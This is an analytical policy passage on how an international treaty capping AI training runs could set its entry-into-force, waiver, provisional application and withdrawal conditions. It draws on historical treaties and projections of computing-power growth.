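The Kyoto Protocol avoided arguments about data by fixing the figures in advance. It counted only the 1990 emissions that industrialised countries had reported by the day governments adopted the protocol. Ukraine, a large emitter, reported later, so its ratification did not count towards the emissions threshold. This was arbitrary, but everyone could see the figures before signing and no one could change them afterwards. An AI treaty could attach a similar fixed table of states' computing power and leave Taiwan out.

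A frozen table would quickly become outdated. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If total capacity kept growing at 2.6 times a year, the capacity recorded in a table would be only about 15 per cent of the world total two years later. Shares change more slowly than totals because all the main buyers are expanding at once, but a country could still go from almost nothing to a major holder while the table showed its share as negligible.

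The shipping treaties use current figures instead, which stay up to date but let countries manipulate their shares. A country near the threshold could buy chips to gain a veto, or move them abroad to avoid having one. A rival could also change that country's share. The United States decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. If China received them all, its share would rise by about four percentage points, based on figures for the end of 2025. American export licensing could therefore affect whether a treaty could enter into force without China.

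### Names or shares?

The great advantage of shares over names is that they allow substitutes. If the Kyoto Protocol had named the United States, it would never have taken effect. Because it required a percentage of emissions instead, Russia and others could make up the total, although the protocol then put no limit on the largest emitter of the time. This is of little use to an AI treaty, because no combination of other countries can replace 72 per cent of the world's computing power, and a cap that started without China would leave the closest competitor free to catch up.

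Names are also easier to apply, because a percentage requires agreement on a unit, a date, a data source and a rule about ownership, and each choice favours somebody. But if a third country built a frontier industry before the treaty took effect, a clause naming two states would let the treaty start without that country. This would be less serious than it sounds, because the parties could still press the third country to join, and the clause would still have brought in the two states it named.

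India's anger at the test ban shows that a government may resent being on a list, even an indirect one. A formula can be more tactful, but Russia knew that everyone was waiting for it to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, although the entry-into-force condition didn't name it. China might even find a list more flattering. A clause that named the United States and China would treat them as equals, while a table of computing power would show the United States with 72 per cent and China with 10. The table would also show China that almost any threshold would give the United States a veto and that only a very high one would give China the same.

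Naming the two powers is the better choice for a treaty drafted in late 2026. A share condition suits a problem with many sizeable contributors, such as emissions or shipping, where a treaty can still work if any one country stays out. The same could become true of AI computing power if chips became plentiful and a dozen countries had large stocks of them, but a cap on training would then be much harder to enforce, whichever condition the treaty used.

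## How can a treaty wait for great powers without being stuck?

If a treaty requires the United States and China to join before it enters into force, its drafters can still let willing states start early, bring part of the treaty into operation at signature, or set a date after which the governments that have ratified may change the condition. Other treaties have used most of these devices. They have worked better when parliaments were slow to ratify than when governments did not want to join.

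### Letting each state waive the condition

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its entry-into-force clause sets four demanding conditions, according to the text in CIL's *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a page from a law centre in Singapore. Every eligible state in the region had to ratify the treaty, and outside countries with territories there, such as France, had to ratify a protocol. All the powers with nuclear weapons had to ratify a second protocol promising not to use those weapons against the treaty's members. Members also had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

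Article 28 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco lets any signatory waive some or all of the requirements for entry into force for itself. If a state waives them all, the treaty binds it as soon as it deposits a declaration of the waiver. Mexico ratified and waived the requirements on 20 September 1967, seven months after the signing, and El Salvador did the same in April 1968. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they could set up an agency to run it.

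A treaty that lets states waive its entry-into-force requirements has no obvious starting date. For the Treaty of Tlatelolco, CIL gives 22 April 1968, when El Salvador became the second state to waive them. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* gives 25 April 1969, when Barbados joined, apparently as the eleventh.

By January 1989 the treaty was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty*. But it did not yet bind Argentina or Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. The *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) of OPANAL, the treaty's agency, lists the dates. Brazil ratified in January 1968 but did not waive the entry-into-force requirements until May 1994, so the treaty did not bind it for the first 26 years after ratification. Chile was in the same position for 19 years, and Argentina did not ratify until 1994. The treaty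 took effect for all three after the members had changed the inspection rules.

A waiver in an AI treaty would let Britain or Japan accept a cap on training before the United States and China did, but few states would have much reason to do so. In the earlier ten-state example, a small state that restrained itself alone would lose 3.75 units. A waiver makes more sense for duties that are useful without the great powers, such as checking who buys AI chips. The treaty would also need institutions that could work without the great powers. Under the second MIRI draft, a state that waived the condition early would have an empty governing council and no inspectors to approve its medium-sized training runs.

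### Applying the treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains that provisional application creates a binding obligation and a state is legally responsible if it breaks the rules it is applying. This obligation is much stronger than the interim duty that comes with signature.

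Provisional application is also easy to end. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission considered adding a notice period but decided against it. If an AI treaty did not require one, a government could end its provisional limits one day and its companies could start a forbidden training run the next.

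The best-known example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which governments applied provisionally for nearly half a century. It could not fully enter into force until governments with 85 per cent of the signatories' external trade had accepted it, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Several delegations warned that this could take a long time, so eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948. Their protocol, reproduced in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, had its own named-state condition, which required all eight to sign by 15 November 1947, sixteen days after the date of the text.

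The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade's condition for full entry into force was never met. Governments applied the agreement provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s, and any of them could leave on sixty days' notice.

The drawback was an exception for existing laws. Governments had to apply the second part of the agreement, which contained many of its trade rules, only as far as their legislation of October 1947 allowed. Brazil could therefore keep a 1945 law that taxed foreign goods more heavily than Brazilian ones, because only its congress could change that law. The negotiators had expected a broader trade charter to replace the agreement soon, but in 1989 a panel was still deciding whether the exception covered Norway's restrictions on imported apples and pears.

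An exception like this would do more damage to an AI treaty. A president who applied a training cap provisionally would have to rely on existing powers, and no American law limits the size of a training run. The president could probably share information and tighten controls on chip exports, but not punish a company for training too large a model.

Provisional application also rescued the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. It needed ratification by every party, of which there were 29 after the Soviet Union broke up. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Last Crisis* describes how diplomats realised in June 1992 that Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan would not ratify in time for a summit in July. The other 26 had more than 90 per cent of the weapons. The American ambassador, Lynn Hansen, decided that "we have to provisionally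 implement the whole treaty". Government lawyers in Washington rejected the idea at first, but the president and key senators approved it.

All 29 states signed the arrangement on 10 July. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), they agreed to apply the whole treaty for up to 120 days from 17 July. They also agreed to count every deadline from that date, so late ratifications could not delay the destruction of weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited the last ratifications on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November, less than a week before the 120 days ran out.

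The three late states were willing to be bound and signed the arrangement themselves, and the United States had already ratified. An AI treaty could use the same method if, for example, the US Senate had approved it and China's legislature was due to vote in the spring. The method would not help if the Senate had refused. American senators would certainly agree with the Commission's guide, which warns that provisional application is not a way around domestic procedures.

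### Ratifying only if a rival does

A state can also make its own ratification conditional on great powers joining, instead of putting that condition in the treaty. Several governments did this with the 1919 Washington convention limiting working hours in industry. None wanted to pay for shorter hours while its competitors' factories ran longer.

Hansard (1938), the record of Britain's parliament, lists eighteen states that had ratified the Washington Hours Convention outright and four that had done so conditionally. France's ratification would take effect only when Germany and Britain had also ratified. Italy's required ratification by Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland, and Austria and Latvia had conditions too. According to Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention*, a British minister told parliament in 1927 that Austria, Italy and Latvia had ratified conditionally. Eleven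 years later, all three were still waiting for their conditions to be met. Britain and Germany had not ratified, so France was not bound, and Italy was waiting for all three.

Unlike a named-state clause, conditional ratification lets one great power wait for another without holding up other states. Suppose an AI treaty needed any ten ratifications. The United States could ratify on condition that China did, and would have the same protection as if the treaty named China. Ten other states could still bring the treaty into force, even if both powers refused to join.

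Each conditional ratification should depend on the other state depositing an equivalent document, not on that document taking effect. If the American ratification takes effect "when China's takes effect" and China's uses the same words, both could be deposited and neither ever take effect. The treaty should require the depositary to accept conditional ratifications but not count them towards the ten until they take effect. It should also limit which states a government may name in its condition. Otherwise Japan might wait for South Korea and South Korea for Taiwan, which probably could not deposit anything.

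### Starting with cheaper commitments

Scher and colleagues describe a path to their agreement in six stages, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and their governments begin tracking chips.
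2. The two governments open secure channels and tell each other in confidence, once a year, about their most consequential AI systems and where their data centres are. They also give notice of very large training runs.
3. They lead negotiations on the cap and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time it buys for safety research and for preparing their economies and institutions.
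6. The world builds superintelligence, using what it has learned.

A named-state condition would matter only at the fourth stage. Leaders can make most of the earlier commitments without ratifying anything. If the talks collapsed, inspectors would still have methods that had been tested, and the governments would know more about each other's data centres.

But the first three stages do not limit training, and Scher and colleagues give no dates for them. Two governments could exchange annual disclosures for ten years and claim progress without ever reaching the stage that caps training, while their companies kept building larger systems.

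Drafters could put two stages into a single treaty. Reporting duties would begin once any ten states had ratified, and the cap would begin once the United States and China had both joined. The ozone treaties worked roughly like this. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for that order and would impose restrictions first, then decide later when to relax them. Finke is surely right about the danger of delay, but a great power that will not yet accept restrictions might accept reporting, and the reports would make it easier to check a cap later.

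The United States might not want to give an international agency a list of its data centres if China gave nothing, so even a stage as undemanding as reporting may need some reciprocity between them.

### Setting a date for a second decision

A deadline lets the governments that have ratified reconsider the condition if the named powers have not joined by a set date. The test ban's drafters considered a rule like this and left it out. Agreements on cocoa, timber and other commodities often include such a deadline. For example, if the 1994 agreement on tropical timber had not met its condition by September 1995, the governments that had accepted it could meet and bring the agreement into force among themselves.

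In the ten-state example, if the treaty cannot take effect without China and has no deadline, China gains 6 by joining and nothing by refusing. If the other nine states will start without China after two years, it can refuse and still gain 6 from their restraint once they start, the same as it would gain as a member. It loses only the two years of benefits before then. A short deadline therefore weakens the reason to join, although it also reduces what a hold-out can demand from states that are desperate to begin.

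The United States would be very unlikely to accept a cap without China, because a Chinese company could soon overtake American ones. China would know this, so it would not count on American companies being capped while it stayed out. The deadline would matter more for the rest of the treaty. After, say, a year, the ratifying states could vote to bring inspections or export rules into force, or to replace the cap with a looser one that the missing power had said it could accept.

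The vote should not bind a state that ratified expecting both powers to join. Otherwise, a two-thirds majority of small states could impose the cap on the United States but not the other power, and the Senate would see that risk before approving the treaty.

### Starting without the great powers

Some treaties don't wait for great powers. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines required ratification by any forty states and took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines.

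The landmine convention has done worse recently. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Each borders Russia, which is not bound by the convention and has used landmines in Ukraine. Ukraine, a party, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension. About 160 states remain parties.

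The states that left were the ones most exposed to the great power that had not joined. An AI treaty without China might lose the cooperation of Japan, South Korea or Taiwan in the same way, if Chinese systems began to threaten their security or industries. They are also among the places whose help with chips the treaty would need most.

According to Finke, 95 states have signed the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and none has withdrawn. But none of the signatories has nuclear weapons, so membership requires little of them. A cap on AI signed by 95 countries without advanced AI companies might also keep its members, but it would leave every leading developer free to continue.

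Governments face the same choice over autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. A non-binding text needs no ratifications, so nobody would have to wait for the great powers, but it would not oblige them to do anything. If the great powers insist on a non-binding text, the states that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

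### When a named state leaves

A named-state condition does not prevent a named power from leaving the treaty later. If China joined an AI treaty and then left, the United States would stay bound unless the text provided otherwise.

Drafters could leave out any right to withdraw. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state then cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Finke would prefer to omit the right if no country outside the treaty could build frontier AI. Finke thinks every country able to build it would probably sign, but plans for a more pessimistic case in which some stay out, and expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave. Even without a right to withdraw, a government might try to leave by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which Article 62 allows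 in narrow cases. One likely case, in Finke's view, is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

Leaving can be much easier than joining. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 without a Senate vote. A president who needed the votes of 67 senators to join an AI treaty might be able to withdraw from it without the Senate's approval.

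Two proposals for AI give very different answers:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Grounds | Extraordinary events that endanger supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| What the leaver must do | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing further |

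Scher and colleagues would have other members oversee the removal of the chips. A state that left and then tried to build superintelligence could also face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. They acknowledge that these terms go further than those of earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A great power that left in order to build larger systems would be very unlikely to let its rival dismantle its data centres first.

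The paper also mentions stronger methods that its draft does not use. Each power could install switches able to shut down the other's chips permanently, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put key data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would deter leaving more than a promise would. But they would also make joining harder, and if the treaty cannot take effect until both named powers join, anything that deters either one holds it up for every country.

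Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build. If an outsider began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The period is short but not unusual, since it is longer than 28 per cent of those in a study of 86 agreements. Finke points out that the five-year term has a different weakness, because companies that expect the limits to end can spend the last year preparing, so that development jumps on the day the limits end.

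Under either notice period, one of the two powers could be free of the treaty before the other. If China gave four months' notice on 1 March and the United States took two months to decide on a response, the United States would give its own notice on 1 May. China would be free on 1 July and the United States on 1 September. American companies' lead is only seven months, so a two-month delay would matter to them.

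The treaty could remove the gap by ending for everyone when one named power leaves, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, but either power could then abolish the cap worldwide by leaving. Tlatelolco has a more flexible rule. If a new nuclear power emerges after the treaty is in force for the whole region, a member that did not waive the condition about nuclear powers can ask to suspend the treaty for itself. The suspension ends when the new power ratifies the treaty's protocol. A similar rule for AI would let the United States suspend the cap on the day China left, while other members decided for themselves and inspectors kept working.

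This would be fair, but the cap might still collapse. The United States left a treaty banning medium-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues fear that an agreement on superintelligence could collapse the same way.

### How long AI can wait

Of the treaties described earlier that gave named powers a special role, the ten that took effect did so a median of about thirteen and a half months after signature. The capacity to train AI would grow a great deal in that time. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.6 times a year, and better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, effective capacity would grow almost eightfold a year, doubling about every four months.

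| Wait | Treaty with a similar wait | Growth in effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1.4 times |
| 13½ months | Median of the ten treaties | 10 times |
| 2 years | Conventional forces in Europe | about 60 times |
| 3 years | Test ban, before its members could first call a conference on the delay | about 470 times |

These figures hold only if both trends continue, and they measure what all the world's chips could do together, not the size of any one model. The last row in particular is not a forecast. Still, the figures suggest that a deadline of several years, which might suit a nuclear treaty, is far too long for an AI treaty. They are also a reason to agree on inspections before signature, so that countries do not spend the wait arguing about how to inspect each other.

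### A sample clause

A treaty written in late 2026 could combine several of these devices. In plain words, its final clauses might provide that:

- From signature, each state applies the reporting rules provisionally, as far as its existing laws allow. It registers large groups of chips and reports large training runs. It can stop on sixty days' notice.
- The reporting rules and the organisation that runs them enter fully into force after any ten states ratify.
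- The cap on training takes effect thirty days after both the United States and China have deposited their ratifications. Either may make its ratification of the whole treaty conditional on the other's deposit.
- Any other state may waive that condition and accept the cap early.
- If the cap is not in force a year after signature, the states that have ratified meet to decide what to do. They may start or change the cap by a two-thirds vote, but only for states that agree.
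- A state may leave on six months' notice. If the United States or China leaves, any other party may suspend the cap for itself from the same day. The reporting rules continue.

Models trained after the treaty was signed would not be exempt as "existing" models when the cap took effect. This rule borrows from the conventional forces treaty, whose members counted their deadlines from a date before it entered into force.

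*Both powers ratify.* Suppose governments sign on 1 January, the United States deposits its ratification on 1 September and China deposits on 1 November. The cap starts on 1 December. If the trends hold, effective capacity will have grown more than sixfold by then. Companies can still train very large models in the meantime, but they have to report them, and they gain less from rushing because those models will fall under the cap. The United States is never bound alone. The clause works best in this case, but the case depends on the Senate approving a major treaty in eight months.

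If the United States ratifies and China does not, the cap binds neither of them. The reporting rules can still take effect with ten other states, and the treaty's organisation can train inspectors and track chip sales. When the members meet a year after signature, the United States will almost certainly decline to start the cap without China, and it may also stop reporting its own data centres. The treaty would still avoid the complete standstill of a strict named-state clause, and countries that make chips would have somewhere to coordinate, but no leading developer would have slowed down.

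China could use the same meeting to ask for a higher cap or an end to chip export controls. The others might agree, which could be worthwhile if the resulting cap bound both powers. The clause cannot stop a hold-out from bargaining, but it gives the other states something to do in the meantime, so they are under less pressure to accept a bad offer.

If China gives notice of withdrawal in the third year, the United States has six months to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its exit. Both countries can resume large training runs on the same day, so China gets no legal head start, although it may have prepared in secret before giving notice. Inspectors keep their access to the remaining members, and the cap can take effect again if China returns.

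The renewed race could be faster than the one the treaty interrupted. A cap on training runs does not stop companies from buying chips to run the models they already have. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be nearly eighteen times as large after three years, and both powers could switch much of their share to training within weeks. Limiting the number of chips as well would reduce that danger, but it would make the treaty more expensive and give both powers another reason not to ratify.
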